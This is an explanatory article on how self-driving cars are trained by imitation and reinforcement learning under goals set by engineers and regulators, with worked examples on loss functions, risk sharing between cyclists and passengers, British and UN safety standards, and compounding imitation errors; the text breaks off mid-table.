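# How self-driving cars learn from data under goals set by their programmers

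## What is learned and what people set in advance

A self-driving car observes the road through cameras, and many also use radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). A computer steers, brakes and accelerates. Some of these cars, called Level 2, need a person behind the wheel who watches all the time. A Level 4 car needs no driver, at least within certain areas and conditions. Ten years ago, engineers wrote much of the decision-making code by hand. Many developers now train a neural network on recorded and simulated driving instead. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values.

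People set the goals of the training. They choose which drivers the network copies, what it is rewarded for, what it must never do and how well it must drive before it goes on the road. Nobody writes out the resulting behaviour in advance, and it can differ from what those people intended.

### Policy, loss and reward

The trained part of the car is its driving policy, a function that takes in observations and returns a plan. In symbols:

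y = π(o; θ)

Here o is the observation, which consists of camera images, the car's speed, and the route instruction. The output y is the trajectory, the car's planned positions and speeds over the next few seconds. The parameters θ are the values that training adjusts.

The policy in *PiDrive Paper*, a student project from a Stanford course, is a small example. It takes one front-camera frame, a few numbers about the car's own motion and a navigation command in words. It returns 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one pair for each tenth of a second, and a simple model of vehicle motion turns those 128 numbers into a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Commercial systems take in far more. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, the system built by Wayve, a London company that sells driving software to carmakers, takes in tens of millions of numbers ten times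 a second.

Training needs a measure of how well the policy is doing. In imitation learning that measure is a loss, the gap between the policy's plan and what a recorded driver did. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the task as finding the θ that minimises

(1/N) · Σ ℓ(yᵢ, π(oᵢ; θ))

where N is the number of recorded examples, yᵢ is the recorded driver's action or path in example i, and ℓ is the chosen measure of the gap.

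A toy policy with one parameter, θ, shows how the adjustment works. The policy brakes at θ times the car's speed. In the training example, a recorded driver travelling at 10 m/s braked at 2 m/s². With θ = 0.1, the policy brakes at 1 m/s², so the squared error is (1 − 2)² = 1. The slope of that error with respect to θ is 2 × (1 − 2) × 10 = −20, so raising θ lowers the error. Subtracting 0.001 times the slope from θ gives θ = 0.12. The policy then brakes at 1.2 m/s², and the error falls to 0.64. Real training repeatedly adjusts all the parameters at once in this way, using batches of examples.

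In reinforcement learning, the policy produces trajectories, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes high-scoring trajectories more likely, with no recorded answer for comparison. If the reward arrives moment by moment, engineers usually add it up as R = Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, typically a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. People have to devise a formula for the goal when they use a reward, whereas with an imitation loss the goal comes mostly from the recordings.

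### A van in the way

A car is stopped behind a double-parked van on a street with one lane in each direction. It can get past only by putting two wheels over the solid centre line.

A hand-coded system follows rules that programmers wrote. If one of them forbids crossing a solid line, the car waits behind a double-parked van until the van moves. To prevent this, an engineer can add an exception that lets the car cross if the van has stood still for a set number of seconds and the oncoming lane is clear for a set number of metres. A person chooses both thresholds, and anyone reading the code later can find the line that made the car go. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the host Sonya Huang named double-parked cars as an example of the edge cases that the massive hand-written code bases of 2017 had to cover.

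An imitation-trained policy contains no such rule. It returns a trajectory close to the ones recorded drivers took in scenes that looked similar. If most of them checked the oncoming lane and went round, the car will probably do the same. But the engineers may have deleted every recording in which a driver crossed a solid line, reasonably, because those drivers were breaking the law. In that case, the car will probably stay stopped.

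A reward-trained policy has tried both waiting behind the van and crossing the line to pass it many times in simulation. Waiting brought no reward for progress, while passing brought that reward along with a penalty for crossing the line and, occasionally, when an oncoming car appeared, a much larger penalty for a collision. The policy ends up with whichever behavior had the higher average reward, so its decision depends on the relative sizes of the rewards and penalties a person chose, perhaps without considering this situation.

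### Where the goals enter

Reward terms are the obvious place to set a goal, but there are at least six others.

| Where people set a goal | What it can fix | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of data | Which drivers, cities and manoeuvres the policy copies | Situations that no recorded driver met; the reasons behind what drivers did |
| Imitation loss | How closely the plan must match the recording, and which errors count most | Bad habits in the recording; drift away from the recorded path |
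| Reward terms and weights | The trade between safety, progress, comfort and traffic law | Anything for which nobody wrote a term |
| Simulator | Which dangers the policy can practise without hurting anyone | Road users who behave differently from the simulated ones |
| Permitted actions | Motions the car should never be able to plan, such as sliding sideways | The choice among the motions that remain |
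| Run-time limits | A bad plan, at the moment the car is about to follow it | The lack of a good plan to put in its place |
| Acceptance tests | Release of a version that fails | Faults that the tests do not cover |

Of the things people set in advance, the choice of data is the least visible because it looks like routine work. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that his company's system learned to turn right at a red light in the United States and had to learn that it may not do so in Germany. A system of this kind learns the rule from the recordings people choose for its training.

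Acceptance tests also set goals, though they don't change the model's parameters. In a press release from CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, Wayve's head of engineering, Silvius Rus, says that Wayve deploys "only what outperforms what is already on the road". Whether a new version meets this relative standard depends on which measurements are used to compare it with the old one. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, describes an absolute standard in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). It releases a new version only after its safety framework has confirmed "the absence of unreasonable risk", which requires someone to decide what level of risk is unreasonable.

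### Modules and end-to-end networks

The older approach divides the software into modules. One finds the objects around the car, another predicts where they will go, a third plans a path and a fourth turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers define what each module passes to the next, such as a list of boxes with positions and speeds. They can also train the modules separately, so that the object-finding module is scored on the accuracy of its boxes, whether or not the car drives well. If the list doesn't include hazard lights, the planner can't use them when the car is behind the double-parked van.

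An end-to-end network is a single trainable function that turns sensor data into a driving plan. Training uses errors in the final output to adjust all the earlier parts of the network, including those that process images. An early example, ALVINN, published in 1989 by Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University, was a small network that turned a coarse camera image and laser range data into a steering direction. In 2016, engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a much larger network on recordings of human drivers to turn front-camera images into steering commands. Later systems mostly predict a trajectory instead of a steering angle, so software can more easily check the planned path for collisions before the car follows it.

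When a modular car does something odd, an engineer can check the data passed between modules to see whether the car missed a van or saw it and planned badly. This is harder with a single end-to-end network, which doesn't need a list of detected objects to drive, although developers often train it to output one. The two designs have also become more alike. Kendall, who has argued for end-to-end learning since 2017, concedes that the basic distinction is now a little unfair, because every serious developer uses deep learning somewhere in the system.

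### Imitation first, refinement after

Most end-to-end developers use both imitation and reward. Yang and colleagues describe two stages. Imitation first gives the policy basic competence, and post-training then refines it with rewards, with human or automated preferences between trajectories, or with a stronger model as teacher. One reason for the second stage is that an imitation loss misses much of what makes driving good. For example, two plans can be equally far from the recorded path even though one is smooth and the other brakes hard for no reason.

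The other reason involves the difference between open-loop and closed-loop tests. An open-loop test compares the policy's plan with a recording, which does not change in response to the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens this to stepping into a video replay in which the traffic moves but does not react to the car. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what happens next.

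Suppose a policy always points the car one degree too far to the left. At 10 m/s, the car then drifts about 17 cm sideways every second. In an open-loop test, each new frame comes from the recording, with the car back in the middle of its lane, so the error stays small. In a closed loop, the car continues from wherever the policy has steered it, so the drift adds up. A car 1.9 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so it reaches the line in under five seconds. A better policy would steer back, but human drivers seldom wander out of their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

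Refinement normally keeps the policy close to the one learned by imitation, often by adding a penalty for moving away from it. This protects what the policy has already learned, but it also limits what refinement can add. If no driver in the recordings crossed a solid line to pass a van, the policy may never try that maneuver, and a reward for progress would then be unable to reinforce it.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a published example of the two-stage order. Its model plans a path and also writes out its reasoning in words. In closed-loop simulation, the finished model left the road 35% less often than a baseline that only planned a path, and had 25% fewer close encounters. The reinforcement learning stage raised the quality of the written reasoning by 45%, but this figure warrants some caution because a large reasoning model graded the reasoning, and feedback from a large reasoning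 model was also part of the training signal.

### What Waymo, Tesla and Wayve say they do

These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can check little of them.

Waymo operates Level 4 cars and reports more than 200 million driverless miles. Its 2025 account describes three systems built from one large model: a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic that grades driving. The Driver trains by reinforcement learning inside the Simulator. In a second, slower cycle, the Critic flags poor driving from real trips, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and the revised Driver goes through simulation again before release. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers and says that its driverless mileage now far exceeds them. The Driver therefore learns largely from corrected versions of its own driving, and the Critic's standards shape how it drives, much as the choice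 of human drivers used to. Those standards include safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking, but Waymo doesn't publish their weights, so the list doesn't determine how long a car should wait behind a van. The company warns that without a good Critic the Driver would be "grading its own homework", which is a fair concern when the two share the same underlying model.

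Tesla sells a supervised system called Full Self-Driving. According to Fortune (2025), the company replaced hand-written commands with an end-to-end network in 2024, first for city streets and then, at the end of September, for highways. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, described the end-to-end idea in a post reported by Teslarati: "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Tesla has since added rewards. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 ‘Lite’ Release Notes* (2026) list reinforcement learning among the improvements that Tesla passed from its newer cars to older ones, using the newer system as teacher. For version 14.3, released in April 2026, Clubic's *FSD v14.3* describes training on hard cases involving small animals, with specific rewards for proactive safety, though release notes of this kind don't give the formulas for the goals they name.

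Wayve puts the most emphasis on breadth of data. Alex Persin, who leads its pre-training team, says in *AI that drives change* (Welsch, 2026), an article published by Wayve's investor Microsoft, that the model first learns how objects move and how speed and actions change what the cameras will see. He compares this to the 16 years a person lives before taking driving lessons. Kendall adds that Wayve searches its data for unusual events and scenes where the system does badly, and focuses further training on them. He also says that recordings of human driving show where assertive driving becomes aggressive, and that Wayve can "draw a clean line there". Somebody at Wayve has to decide where that line goes, which sets a goal for the system just as a reward term does.

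The companies disagree about how far to trust the network. Waymo keeps a separate layer that checks each planned trajectory, and its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Kendall thinks that combining a rule-based system with a learned one often gets "the worst of both worlds". The technology chief of Nissan, which plans to sell cars with Wayve's system, calls it the most advanced but finds it hard to see how it makes decisions (Reuters, in Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, 2026). In the same article, Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be quicker to develop but declines to call either approach safer. Waymo's mileage shows that a learned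 system with a separate check can operate without a human driver in the car. Wayve's rides in London, which began in September 2026, still have a licensed driver on board, so they do not yet show whether a driverless car can do without the check.

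## Deciding what the car should aim at

Engineers have to replace "drive well" with quantities that a car or a simulator can measure, because a computer cannot train towards the phrase itself. Their lists usually include avoiding collisions, obeying traffic law, making progress, riding smoothly, and behaving in ways that other people can predict, though each measure leaves out part of what driving well means.

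Collisions are too rare to guide training from one second to the next, so engineers often use a stand-in such as time to collision, which is the gap to the road user ahead divided by the speed at which the car is closing it. A car doing 15 m/s, 30 m behind a cyclist doing 5 m/s, has a time to collision of 30 / (15 − 5) = 3 seconds. If the car then pulls out and passes with 40 cm between its mirror and the cyclist's elbow, their paths never cross, so the time to collision is infinite and the pass counts as perfectly safe. An engineer can add a minimum sideways gap of 1.5 m, but then the car may refuse to pass on a narrow street where a human driver would pass slowly, so the minimum gap has to depend on speed too. Each fix brings the measurement closer to what people mean by safe driving and adds another number that somebody has to choose.

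| Goal | A possible measurement | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | Time to collision; smallest gap to another road user | Frightening someone without touching them; causing a crash between two other vehicles |
| Obey traffic law | Infractions per kilometre | The difference between clipping a solid line to pass a van and running a red light |
| Make progress | Distance covered along the route | Good reasons to wait, such as an ambulance |
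| Ride smoothly | Acceleration, and jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) | The emergency stop that a passenger would be glad of |
| Be predictable | How likely the car's next move is under a model of human driving | Whether the pedestrian at the kerb understood what the car was about to do |

Predictability is probably the hardest of these to measure, because it depends on what other people expect. It can also conflict with the law. Where most drivers roll through stop signs, doing the same is predictable. Developers settle these conflicts by weighting or ranking the goals.

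### The careful and competent driver

British law uses a good human driver as a standard for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel safely and legally without a person in control. "Legally" means with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", which roughly amounts to keeping the probability of an infraction below some threshold ε, though the Act gives no value for ε. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, for which the Act relies on a separate Statement of Safety Principles. Ministers must frame the statement so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

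The statement is still a draft, published in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). CMS expects the Act to take full effect in the second half of 2027. Under the draft's ten principles, a self-driving vehicle should, among other things, follow traffic law and the Highway Code, keep control, respond to hazards early, adapt to road and weather conditions, behave predictably and stay within the limits of its design.

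It sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver and no higher. That is already above the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it, some of them because they wanted something more ambitious. The Department for Transport argues that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that a higher standard would delay the safety benefits by requiring more of developers than international rules do.

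The department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it because Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to produce the evidence, risk varies between types of road, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. Collisions can also be counted only once the vehicles are on the road, which is too late to help decide whether to allow them there. So the draft describes behaviours that an examiner could test, and the department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. This is a bigger assumption for a trained network than for a person. An examiner who watches a learner handle a roundabout can assume a good deal about how the learner will handle a slightly odd one, but a network may do well on every manoeuvre in the test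 and badly on one that resembles none of its training data.

One principle is that when developers use human driving to train or judge a vehicle, the recordings should come from comparable places and adequately represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A developer that trains on whatever its fleet happened to record would have trouble showing that its data meets this standard.

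The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete standard for automated lane-keeping systems. It would define a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Assessors could then compare the car with a real person, though the standard still wouldn't be an equation.

### What the United Nations rules ask

Many countries approve cars under shared rules set through a United Nations agreement. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum voted on draft Regulation No. 185, which would require an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). In a notice dated 30 July, the UN gave the countries in the agreement six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will become binding at the end of January 2027 on those that have not opted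 out.

The draft requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", but only "as a general concept". Most of the detail is about the manufacturer, which must run an audited safety management system, monitor its cars after sale, and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is free of unreasonable risk. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the text relies more on these duties than on strict tests with a pass mark, according to session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let each manufacturer explain how it applies the human-driver concept, with no single method presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore compare their cars with quite different imaginary drivers and both win approval.

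A parallel UN text covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a rule from the draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS is the automated driving system). A simulator can detect every collision, but it is harder to program a test for whether the car caused it. A car that another driver hits from behind at a red light did not cause the collision. If it was hit after braking hard for a plastic bag, the answer is less clear. *ADS* (2026), from the engineering standards body SAE, proposes that manufacturers determine the cause of test collisions by root cause analysis, meaning that people investigate each one afterwards. Training in simulation may involve millions of collisions, too many for people to investigate, so engineers have to substitute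 a crude rule about fault. The policy then learns to avoid whatever is its fault under that rule.

An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, gives an example of a goal translated fully into numbers. One of its appendices contains a simple model of how a competent driver responds when another car cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then needs 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

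Suppose the automated car is doing 20 m/s and a car doing a steady 10 m/s cuts in ahead. The gap closes at 10 m/s, so the model driver loses 11.5 m before touching the brake. The gap shrinks by about 5.5 m more while the braking builds up and about 4 m under full braking, until the speeds match, for a total of 21 m. If the gap was 25 m when the danger became noticeable, a competent driver would have avoided the crash, and the automated car must too. If the gap was 15 m, the model driver would have crashed, and the regulation treats the collision as one a human could not have prevented. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that the regulation requires automated systems to prevent only some of the collisions in this category.

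This formula is usable, but it leaves out some of what a careful driver does. The model driver brakes only once the danger appears, while a careful human might have noticed the other car drifting towards the lane marking and eased off two seconds earlier. The formula also covers only one manoeuvre on one kind of road, while "competent and careful" covers all driving. The broader legal phrase, "the absence of unreasonable risk", is even less specific. According to the same review, a regulator could tie it to accident statistics, rule violations or changes in traffic flow. A car that drives very cautiously might do well on the first two measures but badly on the third.

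### The German ethics rules

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. These are not law, but Germany's 2021 act on driverless vehicles adopted some of the same ideas. The rules address who may come to harm more directly than the British or UN texts do.

Some of the rules are easy to program. If injury or damage is unavoidable, human life comes before animals and property. A planner can follow this rule by comparing the expected injuries of each trajectory first and using property damage only to break a tie. The rules also forbid any distinction by age, sex or physical condition when an accident is unavoidable. A reward function complies if it contains no term for these traits, but that doesn't determine how the network uses its camera images. The network should recognise a child on the pavement, because children run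 into the road without warning, but it must not treat the child's life as worth more or less than an adult's.

The commission's rule on numbers is harder to apply, because it prohibits offsetting victims against one another yet accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission compares such programming to vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk before anybody knows who will be among the few it harms. A formula that minimises expected injuries across all future trips seems to fit this reasoning, but one that compares the numbers of victims in the last second before a crash does not. However, the same line of code can implement both. The commission also holds that nobody can standardise or program genuine dilemmas in a way that is beyond ethical question, so its rules exclude a complete formula for the hardest cases.

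### Crash dilemmas and ordinary driving

Surveys have mostly asked about those hardest cases. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of 1,928 participants in the United States. People generally approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but preferred that others buy them. In one survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, of 451 people, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save just one pedestrian. In a third, 393 people rated their likelihood of buying a self-driving car from 0 to 100. The median was 59 without a law requiring such sacrifices and 21 with one.

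These answers are useful evidence of a conflict between what people endorse and what they would buy, but weaker evidence of how cars should be programmed. The participants answered in 2015, when none of them could have bought such a car, and the scenarios told them exactly who would die. People can also favor distinctions that the German commission forbids. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018), a much bigger survey, collected about 40 million decisions from volunteers around the world and found a strong preference for sparing the young.

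Many engineers regard such dilemmas as a distraction. *Doubting driverless dilemmas* (De Freitas et al., 2020) argues that they are extremely rare, that a car could not reliably tell when it was in one, and that it would have little control left by then. This seems right about crashes, because a car that has time to compare the victims can usually brake instead.

A car distributes risk among road users long before any crash. Every time it passes a cyclist, it picks a position in the lane, and moving away from the cyclist brings it closer to oncoming traffic. No single pass looks like a moral dilemma, and nearly all of them end without harm. But a fleet may make ten million such passes a year, and at that scale a small shift in lane position affects how many people are hurt and which ones. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, argued for focusing on this everyday risk instead of moral dilemmas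 in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016).

### Sharing out the risk

Suppose a car on a British road comes up behind a cyclist. Option L keeps the car to the left, close to the cyclist. Option R moves it right, towards the oncoming lane. The numbers below are the chances in a million of serious injury on each pass. They leave out the people in oncoming cars to keep the calculation short.

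| | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option L | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Option R | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

A planner that minimises total risk picks L, where the total is 5 rather than 6. A planner that minimises the risk to the worst-off person picks R, where that risk is 3 rather than 4. Over ten million passes, L leads to about 40 injured cyclists and 10 injured passengers, and R to about 30 of each. R therefore injures ten fewer cyclists but twenty more passengers, so someone who prefers it needs a reason. A fairly good one is that the passenger chose the car and benefits from the trip, while the cyclist did neither.

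Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) built a planner around this kind of comparison and described it in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It is a hand-designed planner, though a learned policy could train on the same quantities. The software first generates many candidate trajectories. For each one it predicts where the other road users may go, and from that it estimates the probability of hitting each of them. It then estimates how badly each person would be hurt, using factors such as speed and mass, so a cyclist counts as suffering more than a lorry driver in the same impact. Risk is the product of the two:

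risk to a person = probability of collision × harm if it happens

Five principles then guide the choice between trajectories. Two are minimising total risk and giving priority to the worst-off. A third is equal treatment, or keeping the differences between people's risks small, which here means choosing R, where the difference is 0, over L, where it is 3. A fourth is a maximum acceptable risk. A maximum of 3.5 would exclude L, and a maximum of 2 would exclude both options, so the car would have to do something else, such as slow down and stay behind the cyclist. The last is responsibility, under which risk counts for less if it falls on the person who created the danger. If the cyclist had just jumped a red light and the planner counted the cyclist's risk at half, the highest risk would be 2 under L and 3 under R, so even a planner that protects the worst-off would choose L.

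The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against planners with other aims, including a selfish one that considered only the risk to its own car. The ethical planner shifted risk away from people outside the car. This is roughly what one would expect from changing the objective, but the test does show that a planner can apply all five principles at once in ordinary traffic, without a special mode for dilemmas. The results are weaker evidence of how much risk there would be on a real road. The estimates depend on the prediction and harm models, and other road users in such scenarios usually follow fixed paths, so a cyclist does not wobble when the car comes too close.

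The same arithmetic exposes a gap in the legal standards. Suppose a careful and competent human would pass in a way that gives the cyclist a risk of 3 and the passenger 2. Option L matches that driver's total of 5, so on a simple count it is equally safe. But it raises the cyclist's risk by a third, and the draft British principles say that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Option R keeps the cyclist's risk at 3, but its total is higher than the human driver's. Both requirements could become formulas once somebody defines "disproportionate" and measures the human baseline separately for each group. A car that waits behind the cyclist for a wider stretch of road may well satisfy both, though it makes slower progress. A planner that compares only L and R would never select this option.

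### The ride people want

Besides avoiding injury, passengers care about how close the car gets to the one in front and how hard it brakes. One possible goal is for the car to drive the way its owner does, which Basu and colleagues (2017) tested in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* They recorded 15 people driving in a simulator and later had them ride in a simulated self-driving car that used several styles, including their own. The participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. They believed the style they preferred was theirs, because they thought they drove more gently than they did.

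Age seems to matter as well. Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems (2018) compared 20 drivers aged 25 to 35 with 20 aged 65 to 84, also in a simulator. The younger group preferred an automated car that drove in their own familiar style, and the older group preferred an unfamiliar one. Both studies are small, and people in a simulator face no real time pressure or danger, but the results still cast doubt on copying the passenger's driving style as a default goal. Developers can also tune a policy to an individual passenger, but they then need to learn how that person likes to be driven, which may differ from how they drive.

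A car's driving style also affects other road users. One respondent to the Department for Transport's call for evidence warned that an overcautious car could provoke more aggressive driving from people nearby. A passenger may enjoy a long gap to the car in front while the driver behind does not. If people drive more aggressively than they would like to be driven, recordings of their driving contain a style that many of them would not choose as passengers.

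## Choosing driving data and training the car to imitate it

In imitation learning, the car's goal is to match the recorded driving, whether or not passengers would choose that style. The imitation loss has no term for safety, traffic law or comfort, so if the recorded drivers stayed only half a second behind the car in front, the policy will tend to do the same.

Engineers still choose ℓ, the measure of the gap between plan and recording. When the policy returns a list of positions, a common choice is the average squared distance between the recorded and the planned ones:

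ℓ = (1/T) · Σ ‖pₜ − p̂ₜ‖²

Here pₜ is the recorded position at step t, p̂ₜ is the planned one and T is the number of steps. Squaring gives large errors more weight. Over ten steps, a plan that is 0.2 m off throughout has a loss of 0.04, and a plan that is perfect except for one step 1 m off has a loss of 0.1. Without squaring, the first plan would have the higher loss, 0.2 compared with 0.1. Other policies choose from a fixed list of small motions, called tokens. Yang and colleagues note that these policies often train with cross-entropy, which is −ln(q), where q is the probability the policy gave to the motion the driver made.

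### Which drivers, and which moments

Everything else about the goal comes from the recordings. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo used only trips on which a safety driver was driving by hand, and left out every mile that the software had driven, fully or partly. They took 30-second segments from nearly 6 million trips and filtered out invalid, dull and duplicate ones, which left 447,000 hours of driving.

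In *ChauffeurNet*, an earlier Waymo team (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) dropped segments in which the car stood still for a long time. They also dropped all highway driving, because their network's view reached only 64 m ahead. Both cuts are sensible, but the first also removes examples of patient waiting.

Tesla had people, many of them in Buffalo, New York, grade videos of human driving. Elon Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, told Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson that "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well" (quoted in Greenspun, 2023).

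Deleting recordings can change the car's behaviour as much as changing the loss. Suppose 70 of 100 drivers left a cyclist 1.6 m when passing and 30 left 1.0 m, in scenes the policy cannot distinguish. Trained with squared error, the policy learns to leave the average, 1.42 m. If an engineer deletes the 30 close passes, it learns to leave 1.6 m. But if the close passes all came from narrow streets, where drivers had slowed down and had no more room, deleting them leaves the policy with no example of how to pass there.

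### An obstacle with two ways round it

Averaging does more damage when drivers disagree about which way to go. Suppose half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle 1.5 m to the left and half pass it 1.5 m to the right. If x is the sideways position that the policy plans, with 0 straight ahead, the average squared error is

½(x − 1.5)² + ½(x + 1.5)² = x² + 2.25

The average squared distance is lowest at x = 0, where the car hits the obstacle. The loss there is 2.25, compared with 4.5 for a correct pass on either side. More recordings don't help, because the average of a million such passes is still 0. Plain distance isn't much better, because the loss is then 1.5 at both passes and everywhere between them, so training doesn't favor passing the obstacle over hitting it.

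A policy avoids this if it can return several trajectories with a probability for each. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the policy gives the left and right trajectories a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. If it gives 0.2 to the middle and 0.4 to each side, the loss rises to 0.92. Training therefore pushes the probability of the middle trajectory towards zero.

The car must still follow one trajectory, and averaging the candidates would cause the crash again. Baniodeh and colleagues' model predicts motion tokens one after another, so running it repeatedly gives different futures. In their driving tests, they drew 128 trajectories at every step and chose the one closest on average to the others, with a bonus for progress along the route.

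This rule picks a typical trajectory instead of an average one, but it might not reject a bad one. If 64 of the 128 trajectories go left, 63 go right and one goes through the middle, the left-hand ones and the middle one tie at an average distance of about 1.49 m. The rule could then pick the middle one, because it doesn't swerve and so may earn a larger progress bonus. The car is protected because a well-trained model hardly ever produces the middle trajectory.

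### How small errors grow

In a closed loop, small errors can add up, as they did for the car that pointed one degree too far left. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly this can get worse. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a wrong action at any one step, measured in the situations that the expert met. Let T be the number of steps. Their bound is

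J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the total cost of a drive, at most 1 per step, π is the policy and π* is the expert. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds at ten decisions a second, T²ε is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If errors did not compound, the expected number would be Tε = 0.1.

The hundredfold difference arises because ε applies only to familiar situations. After one mistake the car may be somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case the policy then gets every remaining step wrong. A mistake at the first step can therefore lead to 100 wrong steps, a mistake at the second to 99, and so on. The expected total is about 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 5.05. The bound of 10 is looser but grows in the same way. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the 0.1 but quadruples the 10.

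In real driving, a mistake usually matters less, since a car that is 10 cm off its line can steer back. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a second bound for this case. The extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 3, the bound in the example is 0.3 instead of 10. But ε now has to be small in the situations that the policy itself gets into, and recordings of good drivers contain few of those.

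Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples in a loop:

1. Train a policy on the expert's own drives.
2. Let the policy drive, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each one.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and go back to step 2.

They tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. With plain imitation, the kart did not fall less often as the human player recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger added about 1,000 examples per round. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. The game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, but on a public road someone has to sit in the car while a half-trained policy makes its mistakes.

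For this reason, developers now often use a stronger model instead of a human expert and a simulator instead of the road. Yang and colleagues trace several current methods back to DAgger. In these methods, the policy drives, a teacher labels the situations it reaches, and the policy trains on the labeled situations, usually alongside reinforcement learning.

The squared growth may be avoidable. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that plain imitation with a logarithmic loss (here the same as cross-entropy) can match DAgger's linear growth without new answers from the expert. The proof assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, a single policy for all time steps, and a set of candidate policies that includes the expert's own. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitation got no worse as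 the task got longer.

Human drivers fit these assumptions poorly. They differ over which side of an obstacle to pass on, and they react to things the car's sensors may miss. Foster and colleagues find that when experts vary, the squared growth returns unless a wrong action is easy to recover from. So the choice of loss helps, but a policy for real traffic probably still needs examples of recovery.

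### Braking because the brake light is on

More input can make an imitation-trained policy worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that sees the dashboard as well as the road. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a policy can reach a very low loss on the recordings by braking when the light is on. When that policy drives, it doesn't start braking, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

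The car's own recent motion can mislead a policy in the same way. If a driver brakes for five seconds, recorded at ten steps a second, the driver starts braking at one step and continues for the other 49. A policy that repeats what the car did a moment ago is right at 49 of the 50 steps, but it would never start braking on its own. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

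de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier experiment in a realistic video game, in which researchers trained the same network with and without the car's past path as an input:

| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
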